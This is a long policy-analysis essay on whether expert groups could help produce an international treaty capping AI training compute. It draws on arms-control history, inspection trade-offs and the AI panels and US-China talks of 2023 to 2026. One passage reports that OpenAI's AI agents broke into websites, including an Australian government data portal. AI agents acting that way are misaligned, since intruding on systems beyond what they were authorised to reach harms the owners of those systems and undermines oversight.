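According to Haas, officials turn to specialists when they cannot predict the consequences of a policy, or when their own success depends on what other countries do. The specialists explain causes and effects, which may change the officials' minds about what is in their country's interest. Some specialists gain positions in ministries and international secretariats, where their views can outlast the crisis that led officials to consult them. If this happens in several countries, their policies start to converge.

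A government can't create an epistemic community just by convening an expert group. The American and Soviet delegations in 1958 did not share a policy project, and most members of the first fissile material group came from foreign ministries with conflicting instructions. After two decades of working together, the seismologists came closer to Haas's definition.

The papers in the journal issue tested the theory by comparing officials' beliefs over time, and by comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. This is a better test than checking whether a treaty followed a report, because it looks for evidence that officials changed their minds.

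Haas accepts that the distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow expert preferences, and cites a study of post-war economic planning in which experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict. In the conclusion to the same issue, *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, Adler and Haas (1992) suggest that cooperation may depend on states using their power to support practices that experts helped to create. Networks of scientists supported the US–Russian nuclear programmes of the 1990s, for example, but many of the programmes eventually faltered, and *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* reports that people have often blamed high-level politics.

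### Three accounts of the 1972 missile treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited systems for shooting down incoming missiles. Many strategists thought such systems would make nuclear war more likely. A country that struck first would have to stop only the enemy missiles that survived the first strike, so even a partial defence might make striking first tempting.

The idea of nuclear arms control came from American scientists and strategists. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that the US government chose it as the basis for negotiations, that it spread to the Soviet Union, and that the two countries then wrote it into the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He describes the American experts as several factions with some common ground, so they did not need to agree completely to have influence.

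If Adler is right, experts changed what two rival governments thought was in their interest. But these experts came from one country and persuaded their own government first, unlike a multilateral group, which reports to all the governments involved at once.

Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three purposes of arms control: disarmament, stability and military advantage. A government seeks advantage when it tries to restrict its rival more tightly than itself. Maurer argues that the Nixon administration's ABM Treaty served all three, so officials could support it without believing the strategists' theory. The treaty is therefore weaker evidence for the influence of expert ideas, although those ideas may still have shaped its terms.

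The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman emphasise satellites. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missile forces, with inspections that the Soviet Union refused and American officials privately disliked. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos. Coe and Vaynman explain in an appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that negotiators therefore limited launchers, which satellites could see, instead of the missiles themselves.

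The comparison is useful, but satellites were not the only thing that changed between 1964 and 1972. According to the appendix, a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. By 1972 it had largely caught up, so it might have been more willing to accept limits even without better satellites.

### Focal points

Experts may also help governments that want an agreement settle on its terms. When several outcomes would satisfy both sides, negotiators can waste years arguing over which to choose. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that people in this position often settle on an option that stands out, called a focal point. Haas says one of the things experts do is identify "salient points for negotiation". A jointly tested network of monitoring stations is a good candidate for a focal point.

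A focal point works only if some outcome is acceptable to both sides. In early 1963 the West came down to seven inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which still offered no more than three. If those were their real limits, no expert could have found a number both would accept.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that technical discussion usually concerns how rivals could prove compliance, but that both must first be seriously open to a deal. Some sceptics think they rarely are. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) mocks the assumption that hostile governments will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. But the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of nuclear missiles that could reach targets across Europe, so this scepticism is too sweeping unless "critical" means whatever a government refuses to give up.

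### Why inspections can prevent agreement

Rivals could save a lot of money by agreeing not to arm against each other, but such agreements are rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections are the main obstacle. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

Their model has two states. One could arm in secret, and the other could respond with war or an arms race. The argument goes like this:

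1. Both states would be better off with a deal that saved them the cost of arming and responding.
2. The first state will still cheat if it expects to gain more than it would lose by getting caught. Monitoring must therefore provide some minimum chance of detection.
3. If satellites and spies can provide that chance, the states can make a deal without inspections.
4. If not, the first state has to let inspectors in. The more they see, the harder it is to cheat, but the more they may learn about its weaknesses.
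5. If they learn too much, their government may prefer to attack or build up its forces instead of keeping the deal. The first state will not allow that much access.
6. If deterring cheating requires more access than the first state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

The condition for deterring cheating can be written as a formula. Ignoring the lower value that governments place on future benefits, it is:

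(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total benefit of the deal compared with no deal. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if caught and punished, and k is the cost of arming. λ appears on both sides because success also ends the deal, since the new weapons become known.

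With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the right-hand side is 5 and the left-hand side is 1 + 9τ, so the chance of detection must be at least 44 per cent. If the new weapons were more valuable and G were 100, the chance would have to be at least 89 per cent. Inspections with a 60 per cent chance of detection would be enough in the first case but not in the second.

If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the states could allow as many as they needed. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a deal would then always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

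### Evidence for the trade-off

The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, and checking them would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because they might reveal what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", its shortage of military supplies.

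Iraq is a more extreme example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office in charge of hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

The trade-off may also have mattered more in the biological weapons talks than US public statements suggested. The chief US negotiator mainly argued that inspections would not catch violators. But according to a history that Coe and Vaynman quote, the United States gave up the chance to inspect Russian laboratories "primarily to protect its own biodefense program".

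The trade-off does not explain every failure. Pakistan would still object to a fissile material treaty even if inspections were perfect and revealed no secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can always compensate the other by offering it more in their underlying dispute. Real governments may be unable to offer enough, especially if the dispute is over territory or if voters would punish them for giving way.

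In reply to another common explanation, domestic opposition, Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks would have less to complain about if thorough inspections were safe. This is plausible for politicians who worry about cheating, but less so for those who want military superiority and would oppose even a limit that everyone obeyed.

### How a sensor helped to make inspections acceptable

The INF negotiations show what technical experts can do about the trade-off between inspecting a rival's facilities and protecting one's own. In the talks of 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either.

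One factory was especially hard to inspect because it made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages, so inspectors could not tell them apart from the outside. Opening every container would have revealed secrets about the permitted missile.

In late 1983, the US Defense Department asked Sandia National Laboratories to study ways of monitoring a factory's exits. By 1986 Sandia was working on specific designs, and it built a full-scale site to test the equipment. According to Coe and Vaynman, the solution was an X-ray sensor that measured the second stage, where the missiles differed, through the closed container. American specialists then explained the method to their Soviet counterparts.

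Soviet politics had also changed. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him because they had come to think that inspections would embarrass the military without endangering the country. Without that change, the Soviet Union might have rejected the sensor as another means of spying.

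### What an expert group could change

An expert group could ease the trade-off by designing checks that reveal less information unrelated to compliance, as Sandia did. It could also recommend limiting something easier to observe, as negotiators did when they counted launchers instead of missiles. An international inspectorate might help by reporting only whether a state was complying, but governments might not trust it, because the inspection teams in Iraq were infiltrated.

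Experts could also help in a way that the model leaves out. Coe and Vaynman assume that both states know how quickly secret arming could succeed and how likely inspectors are to detect it. Governments often disagree about both, as they did about underground tests after 1958. Joint trials could give them the same estimates, and might show either that a deal they had thought impossible was safe or that it was not.

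Experts have much less influence over how valuable the forbidden weapons would be or what else a government is hiding at the same site. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) identifies another difficulty, which is that states do not want a treaty to restrict the valuable civilian uses of a technology that also has military ones. A better sensor would not reduce that difficulty.

### Which steps expert work speeds up

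The evidence that expert groups shaped treaties is strongest for the design of verification. Negotiators adopted much of the seismologists' network and used Sandia's sensor, and both contributions are easy to trace from the technical work to the treaty. Someone would have had to do this work eventually, so doing it early probably saved time once negotiations began. It is uncertain how much time it saved, since the test-ban talks still took more than two and a half years.

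There is also good evidence that experts can help governments tighten a treaty already in force, but most of it comes from the ozone treaty. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs soon after the treaty's expert panels reported.

Expert groups have a moderate effect on treaty text. Much of the Council of Europe committee's list of elements reappeared in the AI convention, but negotiators had to settle the disputes over companies and national security themselves.

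Expert reports have a less certain effect on negotiating mandates. The biological weapons report and the Council of Europe study each led to a mandate within about a year. In both cases governments had prepared for a decision, either by letting a majority call a conference or by asking the committee whether a legal framework was feasible. The reports on fissile material and autonomous weapons went to governments that needed consensus to start negotiations, and a few governments objected. The procedure for deciding what happens next may therefore matter more than the report's quality.

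Leading states decide whether to accept a treaty's central limits and ratify it mainly according to their own interests. Experts can sometimes change how governments see those interests, as Adler argues they did with missile defence, but none of the eight multilateral efforts clearly reversed a major power's refusal. The United States and China still have not ratified the test-ban treaty, even though its monitoring system works.

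## The AI panels and talks of 2023 to 2026

By December 2026 no international body had a mandate to negotiate limits on training compute. Governments had set up a scientific panel on AI, a yearly UN discussion, and talks between the United States and China, but these could only study or discuss the subject. They had gone further on other subjects, with a Council of Europe treaty on AI that doesn't limit compute and a group of experts in Geneva who could now "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons.

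| Body or talks | Who takes part | Output | Step towards a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with support from governments | Reviews of the evidence | Study |
| UN scientific panel | 40 individuals | Yearly reports and shorter briefs | Study |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments and others | Exchange of views | Discussion |
| Bridgetown summit | Governments, companies, scientists, campaigners | A call for a risk-management framework | Discussion |
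| US–China AI dialogue | Officials, led by those responsible for trade | Exchange of views on risks and benefits | Discussion |
| US–China incident channel | Not yet public | Warnings about serious incidents | A practical measure that needs no treaty |
| Track-two talks | Experts and former officials | Private ideas and recommendations | Preparation for official talks |

### The UN's scientific panel

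The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 through resolution 79/325. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the bargaining in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting panel is, on paper, independent of governments, companies and the UN, but four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

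Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel would set its own rules. They did agree that the panel should not prescribe policy. The Assembly appointed the panel's members even though the United States objected.

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve summaries, and each round of reports takes six to seven years. The AI panel reports every year, and between reports it can publish thematic briefs, which get less scientific scrutiny. This pace suits AI better, but any government can treat the AI panel's findings as the opinion of 40 individuals, whereas a government that has approved a summary of the climate science will find it awkward to dispute that summary later. Oweke warns that complete isolation from governments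 can make scientific findings irrelevant to policymakers.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It adds that governments need evidence before they make rules, but may miss their chance if they wait for conclusive evidence. The ozone experts dealt with the same problem in 1982 by recommending a framework treaty, which the AI panel may not do.

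The report covers seven areas, including the direction of AI research, the economy, security, human rights, and governance. Verifying an international agreement is not one of them. The panel could still take up verification in a thematic brief, as the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board has already done. But its job is to bring together existing research, so it could describe methods for finding hidden chips but is not set up to test them. The seismologists persuaded governments partly by running a network for years with instruments those governments owned, and the panel's remit includes no similar work.

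A second, older assessment comes from outside the UN. Governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, including the United States and China, backed a review of the science of AI safety led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The review became the International AI Safety Report, which also avoids recommending policies. Governments therefore already have two general assessments of AI risk. A third would add little, so an expert group on compute would have to do narrower and more practical work.

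### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The panel released its report five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue brings governments together to discuss AI and has no mandate to draft a treaty. The second Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, with the panel's next yearly report as its starting point.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Their presence makes the Dialogue more representative and changes what delegates want to talk about. Many countries lack both the computing power and the trained people to develop AI, so the problem for their governments is a shortage of compute. One proposal in the UN discussions is for countries in the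 same region to share graphics processors, the chips used for AI.

A forum with this membership could still agree to limit the largest training runs, since most of its members could not afford one. But those members would probably ask for something in return, such as access to chips or to the models that a treaty allowed. A compute treaty might need a fund like the Montreal Protocol's, although the fund would not help the countries that the treaty would mainly have to restrain.

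### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, as saying that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in 2026, up from three in 2017.

Guterres used the summit to propose a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Reports differ on how much he asked for. dpa-AFX quotes him calling only for states to "begin discussions" on the framework. In The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he calls on states to "develop within the next year" a framework "backed by independent and credible oversight". A year would be fast, since the group on autonomous weapons took about two years after it became a formal body to agree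 on guiding principles.

Neither version asks for a binding treaty. Gill said before the summit that the framework was a structure countries could use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. Mediafax's Romanian report *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* likewise says the meeting did not aim to adopt binding rules.

The framework would combine safety tests, standards and transparency. Independent evaluators would test advanced models, and countries would tell each other about serious incidents. *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (WAM, the United Arab Emirates' news agency, 2026) reports that Guterres also wanted comparable assessments and common terminology, without a single model for every country. Shared terms could help later negotiators, who would need to agree on the meaning of words such as "training".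 But the framework would not require countries to declare their chips.

Low-income countries need help with safety. According to Gill, rich countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Guterres has proposed a fund to build such capacity, with a goal of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the hosts' closing statement lists no donors.

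The summit gave no body a mandate. Its closing text was a political call by the hosts, and Secretary-General Guterres cannot instruct states to negotiate. The General Assembly could take up his proposal by majority vote, but he leaves office at the end of December and can only recommend it to his successor. The summit also left out military uses of AI, which a compute treaty would have to address.

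It is unclear who will join. HeadTopics reported that a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts were due to attend, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. According to the newspaper, Gill and Renata Dwan noted in an article on international AI safety that neither country supported some earlier central initiatives. Whether a government attends is again weak evidence of whether it wants rules.

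Smaller groups of states have also made appeals. Thirty-two states and the European Commission have signed one by Norway and Finland for controls on frontier AI models. By the time of the summit, 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, which France promotes. In a video message to the summit, President Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they can sell in a market.

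Macron's idea has something in common with the trade rules in the Montreal Protocol, which made staying outside expensive. It could work on a company that wants European customers, but it would have less effect on a government that trains a model for its own army or a developer that sells mostly at home. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made a similar argument for small countries. She wants buyers to have the right to switch off an AI system as a condition of purchase.

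### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides issued separate accounts and held no second round before President Biden left office in January 2025. The first meeting, spent partly on complaints, had left officials little to continue with, and it took place less than six months before an American election.

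When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials met in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), but it was the first only within the two countries' regular trade consultations.

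During the state visit, the presidents agreed that their governments would hold a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Each government published its own account. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) says the next round would take place in November, and the White House said it would be "by November".

The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's statement uses "artificial intelligence". The difference did no harm in a general statement, but in a treaty it could matter as much as the word "lethal" did in the talks on autonomous weapons, because "super intelligence" might cover only systems that nobody has built yet.

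The incident channel is the more concrete of the two measures, but it also has gaps. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, a computer intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

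A phone call through such a channel might prevent retaliation for an attack that no government had ordered. In 2026 OpenAI admitted that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has asked how Washington or Beijing would reassure the other if something similar hit sensitive American or Chinese systems.

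A channel of this kind doesn't limit anything, but governments could build on it. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. A similar agreement on compute might require notice before any training run above a certain size. The two sides would then have to agree on how to count FLOP, which would give specialists useful work without committing either government to a cap.

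### An AI dialogue inside the trade talks

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, set up the dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Both are senior enough to speak for their presidents, and the trade consultations they lead had been held eight times by September. Those consultations give the AI talks a regular venue, which the 2024 talks lacked.

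The arrangement also exposes the AI dialogue to trade disputes, the worst of which are about chips. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The rule also covers Chinese organisations that rent computing power from data centres abroad. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent's department was therefore preparing to discuss AI risks with China while helping to cut China's supply of compute.

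China can still buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, with a licence, but Bessent said it had ordered few because it wanted to develop its own. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that, after the trip, Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling it none, although he conceded that China would then make its own. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of bans on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

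The United States is thus already trying to limit training compute, but only China's. This makes a treaty harder to propose, because Chinese officials could take any talk of compute limits as an attempt to make them agree to restrictions they already oppose. But the United States could also offer to relax the controls in exchange for declarations and inspections, and chips sold under licence would be easier to count than smuggled ones. Trump is willing to sell China no chips at all, which suggests that he isn't looking for such a bargain.

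Export controls also weaken the case for a treaty because American officials have less reason to accept limits on their own companies if they believe the controls will keep China years behind. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind". A technical group could test that estimate, but its American members might be reluctant to share what they know about Chinese factories.

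### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says he expects the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

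Bessent was also the source of the most widely reported result. On 20 November he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

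The evidence for this agreement is Bessent's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said more broadly that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This fits Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it, because the reported remark does not mention military decisions.

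| Commitment | Source | In a published official statement? |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Both governments, September | Yes |
| More coordination on AI safety risks | China's account of the Shenzhen meeting | Yes, China's |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, on television | No |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump, at a press briefing | No |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent, in a speech before the meeting | No; he described it as an expectation |

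Bessent had no obvious reason to invent an agreement that China could deny the next day, but he may have made a vague conversation sound definite, since he presented the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements. Even if he described the commitment accurately, it would be hard to apply. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, or which operations count as "major". The word "involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute.

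Trump's "joint guardrails" are even vaguer, because he announced them on 20 November without saying what they would restrict or when the two governments would negotiate them. They would be the first step towards a mandate if they covered training compute, but nothing he said suggests that they will.

It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The presidents discussed AI, and both governments may count that conversation as the promised exchange. Xinhua's account of the meeting and the American reports on the trip do not mention a separate session of officials or a technical group. Officials could have met without announcing it. If they created a group of specialists, they had some reason to keep it quiet while Congress and the press were investigating links between Nvidia and China. For now, the two governments have agreed to talk but have no known body that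 could work through a technical problem between summits.

The presidents expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Track-two talks and the nuclear statement

Unofficial meetings have filled part of this gap. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, several participants describe a busy network of track-two talks on AI between American and Chinese experts. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. One participant in the talks, the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan, says that this "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level".

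He took part in talks on military AI, so he was in a position to know what they covered, but he was also likely to value them highly. "Only possible" is the hardest part of his claim to accept. The United States had already adopted human control as policy for its own nuclear weapons in 2022, and most leaders would agree without much persuading that humans should make the decision to start a nuclear war. More plausibly, the experts found wording both sides could use and showed each government that the other was open to it. That would be an example of experts supplying a focal point when two sides already want to agree.

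Sarah Beran, who was the senior official for China on Biden's National Security Council, gives better evidence because she worked inside the government and describes how ideas moved from unofficial meetings to official negotiations. China cut off military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Beran says the Americans used track-two meetings to test ideas about the level and topics of renewed talks, then negotiated them through official channels. In 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to resume the military talks.

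Both results were easy for the governments to agree to. Talks can stop again at any time, as they did in 2022. The nuclear statement is a political commitment that neither country ratified, and neither can check whether the other is keeping it. A president could abandon it without breaking a treaty. These cases support the view that unofficial experts can help produce a statement, but they provide very little evidence about whether such experts can help produce a treaty that puts inspectors in data centres.

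Privacy is the main attraction of track-two talks. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, took part in several discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She says that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus. But privacy also limits how governments can use the results. If two specialists privately agree that inspectors could find a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, that doesn't mean either government accepts the finding, and other experts can't check it.

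The participants also disagree about what is urgent. American officials worry about cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, while Chinese officials think more about the stability of their political system and making their own hardware. Shanahan says Chinese participants now acknowledge being behind in some areas but think AI is too important to leave undiscussed. Some participants find the Trump administration less engaged with these talks than its predecessors, which makes it harder to pass ideas to officials. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which runs its own talks with China, says such meetings can lay groundwork but need support from both governments to work.

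### Trump's objection and China's alternative

Trump opposes global rules on AI. At the Shenzhen summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", and he has argued that regulation would hold back American companies and help China lead. He also called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people have to watch. His joint guardrails don't necessarily contradict his opposition to global rules, because in a bargain between two presidents the United States can refuse whatever it dislikes, whereas the General Assembly could outvote it.

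If that is his view, the UN bodies are unlikely to lead to a compute treaty while he is president, however good their reports are. Direct talks with China are a better prospect, but they would still have to overcome his administration's belief that American leadership is the best protection. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A limit on training would reduce that lead unless it also stopped China, and officials who hold this view would want very reliable verification before agreeing to one.

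China says it prefers a multilateral approach. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan at a conference in Shanghai and proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation, according to InfoCom's *Παγκόσμιο σχέδιο δράσης για την AI από την Κίνα* (2025), a Greek report. Li described existing governance as fragmented and called for a global framework with broad consensus. A deputy foreign minister suggested to representatives of more than 30 countries that the organisation have its headquarters in Shanghai.

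Li's reasons had as much to do with access as with safety. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, complained of a shortage of chips and promised to share Chinese technology with developing countries. These arguments suit a government that is behind the leader and faces export controls. They don't imply support for a cap on compute, which could make China's disadvantage permanent, as Pakistan fears a fissile material treaty would do to its own. China may also find it easy to support a global framework while the United States is certain to oppose one. China's position would become clearer if someone offered it a treaty with specific limits and inspections.

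### Calls from the companies to slow down

Some of the strongest calls for limits in 2026 came from people who would have to obey them. In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development and stricter safety measures. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and then cooperating globally.

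The companies understandably want others included, because one that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its competitors, and if all American companies slow down, Chinese ones can catch up. According to KPBS, the American companies' push for a global agreement was poorly received in China. A slowdown that began while American companies were ahead would keep them ahead, so Chinese officials could suspect a commercial motive even if the safety concerns were sincere.

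The industry is also divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* lists the heads of Nvidia and Meta among those who want to continue at full speed. A compute treaty would hurt Nvidia directly because it would restrict the chips Nvidia sells. Meta's position is less uniform, since its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay on 22 November warning that humans could lose control to machines far more capable than themselves and urging researchers to leave the "default path".

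So far the companies have agreed only to regulate themselves, in a voluntary accord that several of their executives signed with Trump in September. Unlike DuPont, which could expect to sell substitutes for CFCs, an AI company that supports slower training has no replacement product to sell. Its support may not last if a competitor gains ground.

Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Voters from both parties showed in the November midterm elections that they opposed unlimited data centre construction, though mainly because of noise and environmental damage. That opposition could slow the growth of American compute without any treaty. Trump still wants more data centres and says he will not let American companies build them abroad. If he succeeded, American chips would be easier to count because more would be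 in one country, but other governments would depend even more on American consent to inspect them.

### The case for technical exchange without negotiation

Several analysts want the two governments to cooperate on practical matters without trying to negotiate limits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve discussions with China. But Chan considers "some kind of arms control treaty for AI" "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". LaRoche says the incident hotline could be "a step in the right direction". Sacks wants both governments to signal at a high level that they need to work together on AI safety, including the risk that AI will be used for hacking and making biological weapons.

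They argue that such work is useful whether or not a treaty follows. If American and Chinese specialists compare ways of testing models, each side may catch dangers it would have missed. A government can also join without conceding that it might one day accept limits. But for the same reason, such cooperation could continue for years without bringing a compute treaty closer. Better tests of a model's abilities would not show how many chips a country has hidden, and the results might even make governments more comfortable with training larger models.

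Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, supports clear limits on which military decisions a machine may make, but says there are still no concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start a war or make one worse. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he told VOA. Specialists from both countries could write such scenarios under the existing dialogue. They could do the same for compute by working out, for example, how each side would react to an undeclared data centre and what evidence would convince it that the site was harmless.

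## Would an expert group on compute finish in time to matter?

The case for convening experts depends on training compute resembling the subjects on which such groups have helped. Compute is an easier subject than most of those because two countries have nearly all of the largest machines. But AI developers need less compute each year to train an equally capable model, so a group that took too long could recommend a limit that no longer restrained much.

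### Two countries with 90 per cent of the capacity

The UN's scientific panel cites estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, dpa-AFX reported. A compute treaty would therefore cover 90 per cent of this computing power if those two countries ratified it, whereas the test-ban treaty needs 44 named states to ratify it.

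With these shares, the United States alone would meet the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds rule for entry into force, so a treaty that copied the rule could take effect without China. Negotiators would probably have to require both countries to ratify instead, which would give each a veto.

The other 10 per cent still matters, because a cluster of only 1,000 H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP within about a month. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that enough untracked chips could undermine a limit even if they were a small share of the world's total. Barnett, who works at MIRI, adds that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. He is less worried about new chip factories, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

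Governments would probably have to give up more to limit compute than they did to limit CFCs or nuclear tests. CFC producers had substitutes for their product, and AI companies have no equivalent. The United States and China both expect to gain from larger models, whereas Russia and the United States had already stopped testing when test-ban negotiations began in 1994.

### How fast a compute limit loses force

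Better training methods and better data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Researchers disagree widely about the rate:

- Scher and colleagues use a figure of 3 times a year in their draft treaty.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6 times a year from a 2024 study.
- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50.
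- The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16 to 60 times a year.

The last estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. The older figure of 3 comes from data on pre-training from 2012 to 2023, so the two do not measure quite the same thing.

Ho and colleagues used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta's Llama series to estimate how much extra compute improved capability when methods stayed the same. They attributed the remaining improvement in leading models to better methods. The estimated gain from better methods was about 4-fold, 5-fold or 20-fold a year, depending on the family used, which is the main reason for the wide range.

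The table applies three of these rates to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that stays fixed during a two-year study. The last column uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, under which 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after two years, in FLOP at the starting methods | Limit needed to hold capability constant | Time for 16 H100s to match a 10²⁴ model from the start of the study |
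|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² | 20 days |
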